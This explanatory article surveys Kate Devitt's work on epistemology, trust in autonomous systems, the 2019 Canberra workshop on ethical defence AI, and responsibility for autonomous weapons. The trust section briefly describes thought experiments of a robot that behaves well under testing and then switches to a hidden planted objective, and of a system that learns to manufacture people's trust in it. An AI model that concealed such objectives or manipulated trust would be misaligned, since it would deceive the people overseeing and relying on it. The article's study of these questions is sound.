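# Kate Devitt on ethical and trusted autonomous systems in defence

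## Devitt's background and her theory of knowledge and trust, to 2018

S. Kate Devitt is an Australian philosopher and cognitive scientist who works on the ethics of robots, autonomous systems and artificial intelligence (AI), mostly in defence. Her Queensland University of Technology (QUT) profile, *Kate Devitt*, lists an honours degree in psychology and the history and philosophy of science from Melbourne in 2000 and a doctorate in philosophy from Rutgers University in New Jersey in 2013. She advised students on academic skills in QUT's library in Brisbane from 2009 to 2015 and held a research fellowship at the university in 2017 and 2018. From 2018 to 2021 she studied social and ethical robotics for the Defence Science and Technology Group (DSTG), the research arm of Australia's Department of Defence. From 2020 to 2023 she was chief scientist of Trusted Autonomous Systems, a Defence Cooperative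 Research Centre in Brisbane. The University of Queensland's *Dr Kate Devitt* still lists her in that post, but Tongol, in *Artificial intelligence in defence, with Dr Kate Devitt*, calls her its former chief scientist and an adjunct associate professor at both universities (QUT lists her as an adjunct professor). She has also taught at the University of Queensland, though the profiles don't give the dates. She runs BetterBeliefs, an online platform for weighing hypotheses against evidence, which was in use by 2019.

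Her defence work is part of a debate that uses several specialised terms. An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. King's College London's *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* (2021) treats autonomy as a matter of degree, so machines described as autonomous can differ a good deal in how much they leave to people. International humanitarian law is the law of armed conflict, which includes the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a legal review of new weapons, means and methods of warfare, known as an Article 36 review. Meaningful human control is the disputed requirement that people keep enough understanding of a weapon, and enough influence over it, to answer for its use.

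### Homeostatic epistemology

Devitt came to these questions from the theory of knowledge. In her doctoral thesis, *Homeostatic Epistemology* (Devitt, 2013), she asked how agents with limited minds flourish when information is poor or circumstances surprise them. Aristotle tied a good life to knowledge, but Socrates doubted that people have much of it. If Socrates was right, success must depend on how well people handle their ignorance. Someone looking for lost keys, for example, does not know where they are but can usually find them with a few decent hunches.

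She tried to join two existing theories. Virtue epistemology holds that a true belief is knowledge when it is true because of the believer's competence, and not by luck. Ernest Sosa, who directed the thesis, compares a belief to an archer's shot, which can be accurate, skilful, or accurate *because* skilful; only the last earns the archer credit. Bayesian epistemology holds that beliefs come in degrees between 0 and 1 and should change with the evidence. The rule for changing them is Bayes' theorem:

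P(h|e) = P(e|h) × P(h) / P(e)

Here P(h) is the probability of a hypothesis h before the evidence e comes in, and P(h|e) is its probability afterwards. The evidence confirms the hypothesis when P(h|e) is higher than P(h).

Devitt uses the example of a café robbery to argue that both virtue epistemology and Bayesian epistemology are needed. A police officer considers, among other possibilities, that a retired customer took the money. She has never arrested a retiree, so she reasonably gives the idea a probability below one half. Her hunch is correct, but nobody would say she knows who did it. Virtue epistemology has no good way to evaluate such a hunch, while Bayesian epistemology does not specify when a degree of belief becomes knowledge.

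Her combined account takes its name from homeostasis, the self-regulation by which a body holds its core temperature near 37 degrees while conditions around it change. A person has a rational credence, or degree of belief, when reliable processes that respect probability theory produce it. For that credence to count as knowledge, three further conditions must hold:

- the credence is high enough for the person to act as though the belief were true, and it is true;
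- the belief coheres with a good-enough set of relevant beliefs;
- the person coordinates that set in a way that serves her aims as a whole.

In Devitt's theory, justification rests primarily on reliability. Perception and memory justify beliefs because they are mostly accurate in ordinary conditions, whether or not the person can explain how. Coherence, the mutual support of beliefs, adds justification only when the sources of those beliefs are already somewhat reliable, a limit Devitt shows with an argument from the philosopher Erik Olsson. For example, suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.1, and each of two independent witnesses would report it with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. One report raises the claim's probability to about 0.31, and two raise it to 0.64. If each witness were instead as likely to report the claim when it is false as when it is true,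 two matching reports would leave its probability at 0.1.

Many philosophers go further and ask that each belief cohere with all the others, in what W. V. Quine called a web of belief. Devitt rejects this demand, known as holism. Alvin Plantinga had pointed out that a person might never make all her beliefs consistent, and such a person plainly still knows many things. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield published another argument against the demand in 1994. One way to make a set of beliefs more coherent is to add a belief that ties the others together. For example, the beliefs that Tweety is a bird and that Tweety cannot fly fit together better once someone adds that Tweety is a penguin. But the larger set makes more claims, so it is less likely to be entirely true. The problem becomes severe when the set includes everything a person believes, since even a hundred independent beliefs, each 95 per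 cent likely to be true, have less than a 1 per cent chance of all being true.

Devitt's answer is "chorism" (from a Greek word for partition), the view that beliefs need to cohere only within limited sets, each suited to some goal in some situation. She compares a set to the timber frame of a house, where more timber adds nothing once the frame holds up the roof. For example, someone's beliefs about the snow outside and about a diner's menu can stay separate until they realise that the snow has stopped the delivery van.

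Part of this answer fails. Devitt denies that a larger set of beliefs must be less probable than a smaller one, and offers as a counterexample the belief that she has a hand, combined with a memory of having seen her fingers yesterday. But two claims together can never be more probable than one of them alone, and they are less probable unless the first makes the second certain. She also suggests dropping "bird" and "cannot fly" from the Tweety list because "penguin" already implies both, but for that same reason dropping them leaves the probability unchanged. Her point about the purpose of coherence is stronger, and Klein and Warfield's arithmetic does not refute it. A detective wants to know whether one suspect did it, and corroborating evidence can make that single claim more probable even as the chance that every item in the file is correct goes down.

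Chorism raises the new problem of what fixes the boundaries of a set of beliefs, and it has to rely on coordination to fix them. Devitt describes the legged robot BigDog, which keeps its footing on ice and mud by using some of its fifty sensors and suppressing others, and a hunter on horseback whose eyes, ears and balance give conflicting signals about when to shoot. She argues that a person sometimes does best to let sets of beliefs conflict for a while. Her example is the philosopher Donald Davidson, who walked into his neighbour's house by mistake and explained away the strange furniture because he was so sure he was at home.

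These are analogies, however, and she concedes in a footnote that nobody yet understands how a mind selects the relevant set. Without that understanding, one can use her account to credit a person with good coordination after she has succeeded, but can't easily use it to identify good coordination beforehand. Devitt continued to defend chorism in conference papers of 2014, listed in PhilPeople's *S. Kate Devitt*, and later applied her epistemology to weapons.

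### Trust and trustworthiness

The thesis left most of one large topic, beliefs based on what other people say, to future research. In *Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, Devitt (2018) addressed the related question of when to rely on a machine whose workings the user cannot check. Abbass, Scholz and Reid (2018) published the chapter in their collection *Foundations of Trusted Autonomy*. Two of the three editors worked at DSTG, and one of them, Jason Scholz, later co-authored defence papers with her.

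In the chapter, trust is a state of mind in which a person makes herself vulnerable because she is confident that others will not exploit her. Trustworthiness is a property of the other party, whether a person, an organisation or perhaps a machine. One can exist without the other, since people trust frauds and distrust sound equipment. People can also rely on something without trusting it, as when they accept a privacy policy because they want the service. Devitt also ties trustworthiness to a domain. A recruit who satisfies a drill sergeant has earned trust for certain tasks with certain people, and extending that trust to anything else requires a further argument.

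Philosophers usually add that trust requires more than reliability. We can rely on a shelf to hold books, for example, even though it cannot apologise for failing. Devitt thought this tradition was a poor starting point for engineers and turned to management research, which already dealt with trust in organisations as well as in individuals. She took from it a model in which trust is some function of competence and integrity, T = f(C, I). *Competence* covers skills, reliability and experience, while *integrity* covers motives, honesty and character. The management studies suggest that a single lapse of integrity can end trust where a single incompetent act would not, and that people carry judgments of integrity from one area of a relationship to another more readily than judgments of competence.

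Degli-Esposti and Arroyo, in *Trustworthy humans and machines*, list benevolence as a third requirement for trustworthiness, whereas Devitt treats goodwill as part of motives. The difference matters when an agent is honest and follows every rule but does not care what happens to you. An anonymous reviewer of the chapter objected that reliability is a sign of competence, not a part of it. Devitt replied with the example of a skilled and experienced carpenter whom divorce and drink have made unreliable. The example shows that reliability can vary while skill and experience stay fixed, but not whether reliability is a part of competence or a product of it. Devitt acknowledged that the model needed more work.

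Devitt, Gan and colleagues (2020) reused the model in *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, the report of a workshop in Canberra, and added an example: people may trust a human driver of high integrity over a much more competent self-driving car. Suppose the driver is a tired friend who wants the passenger to get home safely and admits her mistakes. The car brakes sooner and cannot be distracted by a phone, so it is the more reliable choice if all that matters is arriving alive, but it has no concern for the passenger. Which driver is trusted more depends on the function f. If f adds the components, enough competence makes up for missing integrity and the car is trusted more. If f multiplies them, a car with no integrity gets no trust however well it drives. Devitt never specifies f, so the model can describe the passenger's choice but cannot predict it.

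Devitt noted that after the first fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, doubts about the technology spread widely, although human drivers make perceptual errors all the time. One failure of competence may therefore be enough to end trust in a machine, which is the reverse of the pattern in the management studies. She accepted that a single model might not cover both people and machines.

In 2018 Devitt was tentative about whether a machine can have integrity. She wrote that motives, honesty and character may be the right things to ask of the engineers and companies behind a system, but are "perhaps not crucial for the systems themselves". The later report is firmer: systems "do not have intrinsic integrity", and their behaviour reflects the integrity, or lack of it, of the people and teams around them. This view fits most present equipment, and a buyer can use it to decide whom to question.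 In the chapter Devitt proposes that where no individual can vouch for a whole system, people should look to groups that have earned trust in the field, such as regulators, manufacturers and operating crews.

Two of her own thought experiments challenge the idea. In one, a robot passes every test for years and then, in 2025, switches to a hidden objective that malevolent programmers planted, so the dishonesty is theirs. In the other, a system is clever enough to manufacture people's trust in it. If it learned to do this without anyone intending it to, an inquiry into its makers' motives would find nothing wrong. The user would need to test the system's own dispositions, whatever they are called.

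Devitt also proposed that trust in machines rises with their competence up to the human level, then falls as they exceed what people can follow. Her example is the 37th move by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move was very strong, but Lee could not make sense of it. If AlphaGo were a platoon commander giving equally baffling orders, she argues, soldiers ought not to trust it, even if it commanded better than a human. She said that the proposed relationship between competence and trust needed empirical testing, though she put the burden of proof on developers.

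The example combines two possible causes of distrust, because AlphaGo was both better than Lee and opaque to him. A pocket calculator is far better than any human at arithmetic, and people don't trust it less for that. Devitt herself observes that people don't mind following Google Maps without knowing how it works. She also cites an experiment by Matthew Gombolay and colleagues in which participants preferred to leave decisions to a robot, even though they liked their human co-leader better. Opacity probably hurts trust most when a mistake would be grave and nobody can check the decision in time. That would fit the chapter's claim that the threshold for trust depends on the stakes. We might want 0.99 confidence in a brain surgeon but accept 0.65 in a checkout clerk. Similarly, a gripper that drops one capsicum in ten is not reliable enough to lift children out of a boat.

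### Farm machinery

In the same year Devitt applied the model outside defence, in the *Farm Policy Journal*. She later posted a version online as *Cognitive factors that affect the adoption of autonomous agriculture* (Devitt, 2021). In it she asks why farmers might refuse or abandon robots that work. She focuses on partly autonomous machines, which choose their own path across a field while people set the goals.

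The first obstacle is a failure to generate trust. If a fruit-picking robot gets stuck behind a fallen branch, the farmer will probably clear the track and carry on. In the chapter, however, a single misidentified image ends trust in an algorithm. If the manufacturer locks up the farm's data and charges for access, the farmer may give up on the machine. Devitt counts this as a loss of integrity, a quality she locates in the design team, and the two-component model fits this case well. She also counts it as a loss of integrity when a robot, because of what it has learned, picks fruit in an order no one can explain. But the fault there is opacity, which can arise without anyone acting in bad faith, and the model has no obvious place for it.

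Farmers may also lose knowledge when they use autonomous machines. A farmer driving a tractor notices how the place sounds, smells and looks, and later uses those observations to plan. A motion tracker on a cow can show whether she is resting but doesn't detect distress that she expresses by sound. Devitt's third worry is reduced social cognition, meaning less of the thinking people do together. A farmer and an agronomist who know each other well adjust their estimates through questions and banter, and Devitt doubts that a farmer would confide fears and hopes to an app in the same way. She wants that partnership to survive even if software takes over some of the agronomist's tasks.

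As a remedy, she proposes that the agricultural industry develop its own framework for safety and performance, starting from human-factors research in aerospace, a field experienced in high-risk remote operations. She borrows a framework from Kimberly Stowers and colleagues that asks designers to consider the operator's knowledge and temperament, trust that matches what the machine can do, awareness of the surroundings, and mental workload. Reducing workload can also reduce awareness, because the more a machine does alone, the less the farmer knows about the farm. Devitt relied on existing research and ran no trial with farmers, so it remained unclear how much each obstacle matters compared with cost or breakdowns.

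## The 2019 Canberra workshop and "A Method for Ethical AI in Defence"

From 30 July to 1 August 2019, 104 people from 45 organisations met in Canberra to discuss how Australia's armed forces could develop and use AI ethically. Plan Jericho, an innovation programme of the Royal Australian Air Force, began planning the workshop in 2018, and DSTG and Trusted Autonomous Systems joined as co-organisers early in 2019. The workshop gave Devitt a chance to apply her ideas about evidence to a large group. She brought in the academics and scientists, while Wing Commander Michael Gan of Plan Jericho brought in the military participants. Devitt, Gan, Jason Scholz and Robert Bolia later wrote the workshop's report, *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*.

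The participants included officers, officials, lawyers, philosophers, journalists and staff of the International Committee of the Red Cross. The arms manufacturers BAE Systems and Thales also sent representatives, as Computerworld reported, and so did Boeing's military research group. No organisation that campaigns against autonomous weapons appears on the attendance list. One attendee wrote in The Strategist's *Ethical AI for Defence* (2019) that opinions varied but the overall view was that the ethical issues were "significant but manageable", which the attendee did not find surprising given the sponsors. The organisers could draw on people who knew the equipment and the law, but their results don't show whether committed opponents of military AI would accept the method.

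### From principles to a method

The organisers' stated aim was at first to derive and analyse ethical principles for military AI, as Chief Defence Scientist Tanya Monro said in Defence Science and Technology Group's *Ethical AI for Defence* (2019), a press release from the day after the workshop. A Defence spokesperson told Computerworld that the workshop had produced draft principles, and the outlet reported that military doctrine would include a chapter on the subject by the end of 2020.

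In the report, however, Devitt and colleagues state their aim as "a pragmatic and evidence-based ethical methodology" and decline to propose a single set of principles. Participants had noticed that existing lists differed in type and justification and could contradict one another. For example, civilian principles favour telling people when an AI system has significantly affected them, but participants thought Defence must sometimes keep such information secret. A list that includes both transparency and security is therefore little help to someone designing promotion software for the army.

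Although a method doesn't settle that conflict either, it can require a named person to write the conflict down early, make a choice, and answer for it. Devitt and her co-authors say this is roughly what they want from their method.

### How participants weighed hypotheses

The organisers did not give participants a definition of AI. They set up eight tables, each with a military context such as force application (attack), situational understanding or personnel. Speakers gave briefings on military decisions, human factors and civilian AI principles. After each briefing, participants at each table looked for an ethical problem in their context and for evidence about it. A journalist from Australian Defence Magazine joined a group that imagined software for monitoring soldiers' health. In the group's scenario, the software detects that a deployed soldier is pregnant before she knows, which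 raises the question of whom it should tell and when.

Most of the contexts came from the six "warfighting functions" in Australian doctrine, but the organisers left out command because they thought it overlapped with all the others and would confuse civilians. They conceded that the choice was "somewhat controversial", since there was significant evidence that AI would affect command more than any other function. Command still became one of the report's topics, so participants discussed it, but no table was assigned to it. Devitt took it up in later papers.

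Participants recorded their ideas on BetterBeliefs, which Devitt had designed at QUT in 2017 and 2018 with Tamara Pearce, Alok Chowdhury and Kerrie Mengersen. It resembles a social media site, but the basic unit is a hypothesis, and documents matter only as evidence for or against one. Devitt, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian social platform for inclusive and evidence-based decision making*, describe the steps:

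1. A user posts a hypothesis, a simple claim that a reasonable person could accept or reject. The sample claim was that dogs ought to be the only companion animals allowed in the cabin on domestic flights.
2. Users add evidence for or against it, with a web link and a short argument that explains how the evidence bears on the claim.
3. Other users rate the quality of each item of evidence out of five stars.
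4. Users vote the hypothesis up or down.

The software then calculates two scores. The *degree of belief* comes from the votes and runs from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for uncertainty. The *weight of evidence* comes from the amount and rated quality of the evidence, and it has no upper limit. Evidence against a hypothesis offsets evidence for it, so a contested hypothesis ends up with a weight near zero. Plotting both scores on one chart lets a decision-maker see whether a popular hypothesis is also well supported.

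To count towards the Canberra report, a hypothesis needed a weight above 7, a belief score above 0.8, more than 2 items of evidence and more than 11 contributors. For example, if 15 people voted on the claim that military AI should always report how confident it is, the claim would pass the belief test with 13 votes in favour (a share of 0.87) but fail with 12 (exactly 0.8).

The real formula seems to differ a little from a simple share. In sample output from an earlier use of the platform, a hypothesis with five votes for and none against scores 0.9. That fits a standard Bayesian estimate, (votes for + 1) / (all votes + 2), which starts at 0.5 and moves towards the actual share as votes come in. With this formula, 13 votes out of 15 give 0.82 and 12 give 0.76, so the verdicts are the same. But 10 votes out of 12 would pass as a simple share (0.83) and fail on the Bayesian estimate (0.79).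 The formula for the weight of evidence is harder to reconstruct. Devitt and colleagues say in their paper on the platform that its statistical methods are not public, so an outsider can't work out what it takes to reach a weight of 7.

They describe the degree of belief as the likelihood that a hypothesis is true, given the votes, but the votes directly measure agreement. In Devitt's thesis, evidence changes the probability of a hypothesis through Bayes' theorem, whereas on BetterBeliefs new evidence does not change the degree of belief until somebody votes.

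The platform's designers rely on Condorcet's jury theorem to infer truth from agreement. Under the theorem, if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority is even more likely to be right. For example, if 15 independent voters are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 79 per cent of the time. But people in Canberra talked at shared tables, and the platform shows users how a hypothesis is doing before they vote, so their votes were hardly independent. It is also unclear how to measure a voter's accuracy about ethics. The separate evidence score helps because a popular claim with weak evidence still fails, but the same users rate the evidence.

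### The limits of the data

Of the 104 attendees, 56 used the platform. They added 84 hypotheses and 227 items of evidence, rated evidence 637 times and voted 964 times. Each hypothesis received an average of about 11.5 votes and 2.7 items of evidence, and each item received an average of 2.8 ratings. Since a hypothesis needed at least twelve contributors and three items of evidence, many may have failed because too few people had looked at them. Devitt and colleagues call the data "patchy (as expected)" and recommend further study of the hypotheses they left out. They also mention the lack of data from speakers and the short time people had to contribute.

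The organisers had posted some hypotheses in advance, including several adapted from *Ethically Aligned Design*, a set of principles from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). Three of the report's 20 topics (effectiveness, transparency and accountability) have the same names as IEEE principles, and a fourth, misuse and risks, is close to another. These ideas had more time to collect votes than those posted later, though they may well have deserved their place.

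After the workshop, the organisers consulted DSTG, the Australian Defence Force and Trusted Autonomous Systems, and compared the results with existing frameworks before settling on the topics. They acknowledge combining "bottom up" and top-down sources, but they don't list the hypotheses behind each topic or how they scored, so readers can't tell how much of a topic came from the participants and how much from the consultation.

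Devitt also had a commercial interest in the platform. QUT owned the intellectual property, but she was chief executive of BetterBeliefs Pty Ltd, which held a licence to use it by 28 June 2019, days before the workshop's trial of the software began. She declared this in an appendix. The trial cost Defence nothing. She told participants about her interest and referred commercial questions to Pearce, the company's chief operating officer.

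The workshop still gave the platform useful publicity. The platform's makers list it as a case study in their OECD catalogue entry, *BetterBeliefs*, alongside a strategy for Queensland's fire and emergency services and events at a 2023 summit on military AI in The Hague. Devitt's disclosure lets readers allow for her interest in the platform, but only an independent trial could show whether the platform improves decisions. The best evidence in Devitt and colleagues' paper on the platform is unpublished data suggesting that groups who rate evidence harshly may produce more successful ideas, a conjecture they call "purely speculative". Routledge later published the paper with commentaries by Jeroen de Ridder and Erik Olsson, whose argument about coherence Devitt had used in her thesis.

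### Five facets and twenty topics

The organisers grouped the 20 topics into five areas of inquiry, which they call facets.

| Facet | Question | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Who is responsible for AI? | Command, education |
| Governance | How is AI controlled? | Confidence, effectiveness, human factors, integration, resilience, scope, transparency |
| Trust | How can AI be trusted? | Authority pathway, data subjects, misuse and risks, safety, sovereign capability, supply chain, test and evaluation |
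| Law | How can AI be used lawfully? | De-escalation, protected symbols and surrender |
| Traceability | How are the actions of AI recorded? | Accountability, explainability |

Three of the facets resemble principles that the US Defense Innovation Board recommended in October 2019, after the platform had closed. The board's principles were that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A cross-reference in the Australian report still refers to the governance section as "Governable". The law facet is more distinctive, since Devitt and colleagues found no equivalent in the frameworks they compared.

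Under *confidence*, participants discussed what an AI system should report to its user about its uncertainty. Software that can only classify vehicles as tanks or trucks, for example, might report a 95 per cent chance that a tractor is a truck, because its two probabilities must add up to 100 per cent. A useful system would also estimate whether the right answer is among its options, which takes a different technique. Participants weren't sure what a figure such as 65 per cent would mean to a commander in practice.

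*Authority pathway* concerns help for people who are about to use force. In 1988 the crew of the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner they had mistaken for a fighter. The ship's computers had registered a civilian transponder signal, though some of the crew remembered a military one. Software that showed the captain how likely the aircraft was to be civilian might have helped, if he could take this in before he had to decide. But the ship already had the correct reading, so better software would have helped only if it had changed what the crew noticed and believed.

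The facets work better as prompts than as a classification. Effectiveness is under governance and safety is under trust, yet participants call for experiments, simulations and limited live trials under both headings. Transparency and explainability are also in different facets. A more serious limitation is that a team could answer all five questions without asking whether to build the AI system, because every question assumes that Defence will have it.

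### An imagined project

The workshop's participants broadly agreed that Defence needed a practical method, but the organisers developed the report's three tools: a checklist, a risk matrix and a plan for contractors.

One of the report's own topics can serve as a test case. Participants suggested that AI could recognise protected symbols such as the red cross and so prevent attacks like the American strike on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan in 2015. Scholz and the military ethicist Jai Galliott had already proposed "minimally just" AI, which would block plainly forbidden attacks and do no more than that. Imagine a contractor who builds such a module for a guided weapon. Its answers to the six-part checklist might run as follows:

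- **A. Military context:** strikes on vehicles and buildings in a town with working hospitals.
- **B. Types of decision:** whether to continue or divert the weapon in its last seconds of flight.
- **C. Integration with operators, and protection against misuse:** the module diverts the weapon by itself and informs the operator afterwards. Analysts check suspicious emblems before launch.
- **D. Frameworks:** international humanitarian law and a stated ethical theory.
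- **E. Experts:** a lawyer, a military ethicist and a specialist in human factors.
- **F. Verification and validation:** trials with emblems that are faded, half hidden by smoke or false.

Item C raises most of the difficulties. An enemy who paints a red cross on an ammunition truck commits perfidy, a breach of the law of armed conflict, but the module would protect the truck. If the contractor lets operators override the module, they can strike the truck but can also repeat the kind of mistake the module is meant to prevent. Operators may come to treat the absence of a warning as permission to fire, even though an unmarked hospital would produce no warning. In the attacks that participants discussed, the hospitals were already on no-strike lists, so failing to recognise a symbol was only part of what went wrong.

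The checklist helps a team see these problems before the product is finished, but it contains no standard for solving them. A module that misses one emblem in ten and one that misses one in a thousand could both satisfy item F if the contractor had tested them properly.

In the risk matrix, the team fills in eight columns for each activity. An invented row for the same project, turned on its side, might read:

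| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Activity | Train the emblem detector |
| Ethical issue | Law: protected symbols |
| Risk | High |
| Actions | Add images of damaged and hidden emblems, then retest |
| Timeline | January to June |
| Outcome | Fewer missed emblems in smoke and dust |
| Assignee | Head of testing |
| Status | Half complete |

The assignee column may be the most useful, because participants worried that responsibility for AI would be spread across so many people that nobody would be responsible. The risk column is badly designed. Devitt and colleagues ask teams to estimate the risk "to the project objectives" if they ignore an issue, which may differ from the risk to the people the system could harm. The two risks are nearly the same for the emblem detector, since its purpose is to protect hospitals. In the report's completed example, on unjust bias in an algorithm, the expected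 outcome is a lower risk to the project through, for instance, more "stakeholder buy-in". A team could rate a bias as low-risk if its victims had no influence over the project. A separate column for harm to people would fix this.

The last tool is the Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan (LEAPP), which a contractor writes for Defence. It addresses the same topics as the checklist in more detail. The contractor also sets the design stages at which it will run legal and ethical tests, and explains how it will supervise subcontractors and answer the five facet questions. The maker of the emblem detector might have to show, for example, how it checks training images that another firm supplies. Defence could use the plan in an Article 36 review, so its lawyers would learn about the weapon's design while there was still time to change it.

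Devitt and colleagues require a LEAPP when an ethical risk assessment is "above a certain threshold", but never state the threshold or explain how to combine a matrix's ratings into one assessment. They also describe the LEAPP as a tool for larger programs, so it is unclear whether the emblem detector's maker would have to write one. The detector could be a small, cheap piece of software, yet its failure could kill patients. The draft instructions for contractors are visibly unfinished, citing an "Australian Defence Framework for Ethical AI" with "XXXX" in place of a document number.

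The Australian Department of Defence (2021) released the report on 16 February 2021, eighteen months after the workshop, to support the "potential development" of policy, doctrine, research and project management. Air Vice-Marshal Cath Roberts, the head of Air Force Capability, suggested applying the tools to projects such as the Loyal Wingman, an uncrewed aircraft that flies with crewed ones. The report carries a notice that it does not represent an official position of Defence, and iTnews' *Defence considers ethical checklist for AI* reported that the department was still reviewing the checklist internally. Project managers could try the three tools, but the report did not require them to.

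## Knowledge, responsibility and command in the use of autonomous weapons, 2020 to 2023

The Canberra tools set no standard for how well a weapon must recognise its targets before anyone lets it fire. In *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021), Devitt returned to her theory of knowledge to look for one. The paper opens with a story from the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who served with a sniper team in Afghanistan. A young girl herding goats circled the team and radioed its position to the Taliban. The soldiers did not shoot her, although a machine programmed to kill might lawfully have done so.

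Most of the chapter concerns a narrower question, whether a weapon can know the facts on which an attack depends. Such knowledge would not have saved the girl, since a machine that identified her as a lookout would have been correct. Devitt accepts that designers also need a moral framework, and says she is arguing neither for nor against lethal autonomous weapons. But she thinks better knowledge could count in their favour. If a child walks into a building after someone has launched a missile at it, a missile that can detect the child and break off the attack seems better than one that can't.

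### Whether a weapon can know its target

On the traditional account, knowledge is justified true belief. Devitt applies this to a soldier who must decide whether a man is a civilian. The soldier knows he is a civilian if he is one, she believes it, and she has good reason to believe it. If any of these conditions is missing, she lacks knowledge. The man may be a fighter who has hidden his weapon, so her belief is false. She may receive correct intelligence that he is a civilian over a channel she doesn't trust, so she doesn't believe it and may shoot him. Or her only evidence may be that she saw Médecins Sans Frontières treat him, which is poor evidence because the charity treats fighters too.

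In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier argued that a person can have a justified true belief and still not know. In Devitt's version, a soldier in a tank is aiming at a building that is a lawful target. Her data feed, which has always been accurate, shows people walking in front of it. The enemy has taken over the feed and invented the people to stop her from firing. By coincidence, real civilians are walking past at that moment. Her belief is true and she has good reason for it, but she is right only by luck. Robert Nozick required that a belief track the truth to count as knowledge. The soldier's belief does not, because she would have held it even if the street had been empty.

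The luck is harmless here because the false feed prevents an attack. But if the enemy's feed showed an empty street and the street happened to be empty, the soldier would fire and hit only the building. A reviewer who counted only bad strikes would record a success, though the next shot could kill a crowd. An Article 36 review should therefore test *why* a weapon gets the right answer. Testers could, for example, feed it false data and check whether it detects the error.

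Sosa's virtue epistemology, which Devitt had drawn on in her thesis, also rules out luck by requiring competence. Sosa calls knowledge that meets this requirement *animal knowledge*. *Reflective knowledge* also requires some understanding of how one came to the belief. A soldier might have animal knowledge that two fighters are in an abandoned house. She gains reflective knowledge when she can point to earlier surveillance and to footprints that match the enemy's boots.

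Devitt then imagines three autonomous systems:

- **A system built on virtue epistemology** acts only when it knows, so its makers must confine it to a narrow task that it does very well. Her example is the Phalanx gun, which defends ships against missiles. It checks whether an object is approaching, whether the object could manoeuvre to hit the ship, and whether its speed is within set limits.
- **A system built on Bayesian epistemology** acts on rational degrees of belief. A supply vehicle could work this way, steering around obstacles whose movements it can only estimate, provided that a harmful collision is unlikely.
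- **A system that combines the two**, such as a drone, flies and classifies camera images using degrees of belief. Before it uses lethal force, however, it must have reflective knowledge, "with appropriate human input and control".

The combined design fits the ordinary view that deadly acts need stronger evidence. But knowledge requires truth, and a system can check whether its belief is true only by gathering more evidence. In practice, an instruction to fire only when it knows means firing when the evidence passes some threshold. Devitt asks how competent such a system would have to be before anyone released it into combat, but she does not answer. The drone's two standards are also hard to keep separate. Devitt treats image classification as low-risk, but the drone would choose its targets from those images, so an error made under the looser standard could lead to a strike unless somebody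 re-examined the images.

A reviewer also has to know where the weapon will operate. Suppose a classifier flags 99 per cent of fighters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of civilians. Where half the people are fighters, Bayes' theorem gives a 99 per cent chance that a flagged person is a fighter. Where one person in a hundred is a fighter, the chance is only 50 per cent, even though the classifier performs equally well in both places by the usual laboratory measures.

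Devitt says a weapon's approval should depend on how reliable it is in normal or expected use. She thinks testing for this reliability can justify trust even when nobody can explain a particular decision. She also expects reviewers to demand far more competence of a machine than of a soldier, because the same fault could recur in thousands of copies of the machine.

### Responsibility and "cooked" apples

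Even a reliable weapon will sometimes kill the wrong people, and someone must then answer for it. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (Devitt, 2022) takes three conditions of moral responsibility from the philosopher Matthew Talbert. The person must make the decision herself, without coercion (*autonomy*), know the circumstances (*knowledge*), and be able to act on her intentions while it still matters (*capability*). Someone who lacks information is not to blame for the result, unless she kept herself ignorant.

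The political scientist Neta Crawford observed that when soldiers kill civilians, armed forces tend to blame individuals, either *bad apples* who kill deliberately or *mad apples* who have lost the ability to judge what they are doing. Crawford objected that blaming individuals hides the deaths that follow predictably from rules of engagement and standard procedures, when *good apples* do as they were trained to do. Devitt adds *cooked apples*, who are good soldiers in a decision-making system that leaves them little real choice. They then take the blame for its failures or suffer from blaming themselves. She draws on Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which a human operator can absorb the blame when a complex system fails, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

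Her main example is a civilian accident in Arizona in 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The software identified a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact, reclassified it as "other" about a second later, and sounded an alert with 0.2 seconds left. Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one the year before, and the driver was on her phone. By Devitt's account, the law held only the driver liable. Devitt calls the driver "cooked", because decades of research show that people stop paying attention to machines that rarely fail.

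But Devitt also accepts that the driver could have prevented the death by watching the road, and her own rule is that people who keep themselves ignorant can still be blameworthy. The sensible verdict is that the driver and Uber were both at fault. This fits the 2022 paper, where Devitt allows that a person in a crumple zone may be partly to blame. A year later she writes that cooked apples "are not responsible for their decisions", which is too strong for this case and probably for most others.

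Her military example, which participants had also discussed in Canberra, is the 2015 strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, that killed 42 people. The US military disciplined twelve people, including a general, but Devitt objects that nobody at a higher level answered for the technical and organisational systems behind the attack.

To find such problems before a deployment, Devitt proposes that researchers interview operators about the decisions they make with AI. The researchers would ask when the operators felt responsible, free to apply their own considerations, and capable of deciding. She also suggests adapting a New South Wales workplace safety scorecard that covers risks such as overreliance on AI and loss of skill.

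Devitt reports no trial of the interview questions, and they measure how operators feel, which can mislead. She warns that a fluent language model may lead people to agree with it without much reflection, and such people might well say that they felt free. Checking their answers against their behaviour would help, for example by counting how often they reject recommendations that the researchers have deliberately made wrong.

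### Command in advance

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) applies the same three conditions to commanders, whose work had no table of its own in Canberra. A commander may have to answer for many machines at once, such as a swarm of drones. Some machines, such as automated cyber defences, act too fast for anyone to follow. Others do so little for so long that people stop paying attention. In each case, a commander could watch the machines in real time and still lack the knowledge or capability that responsibility requires.

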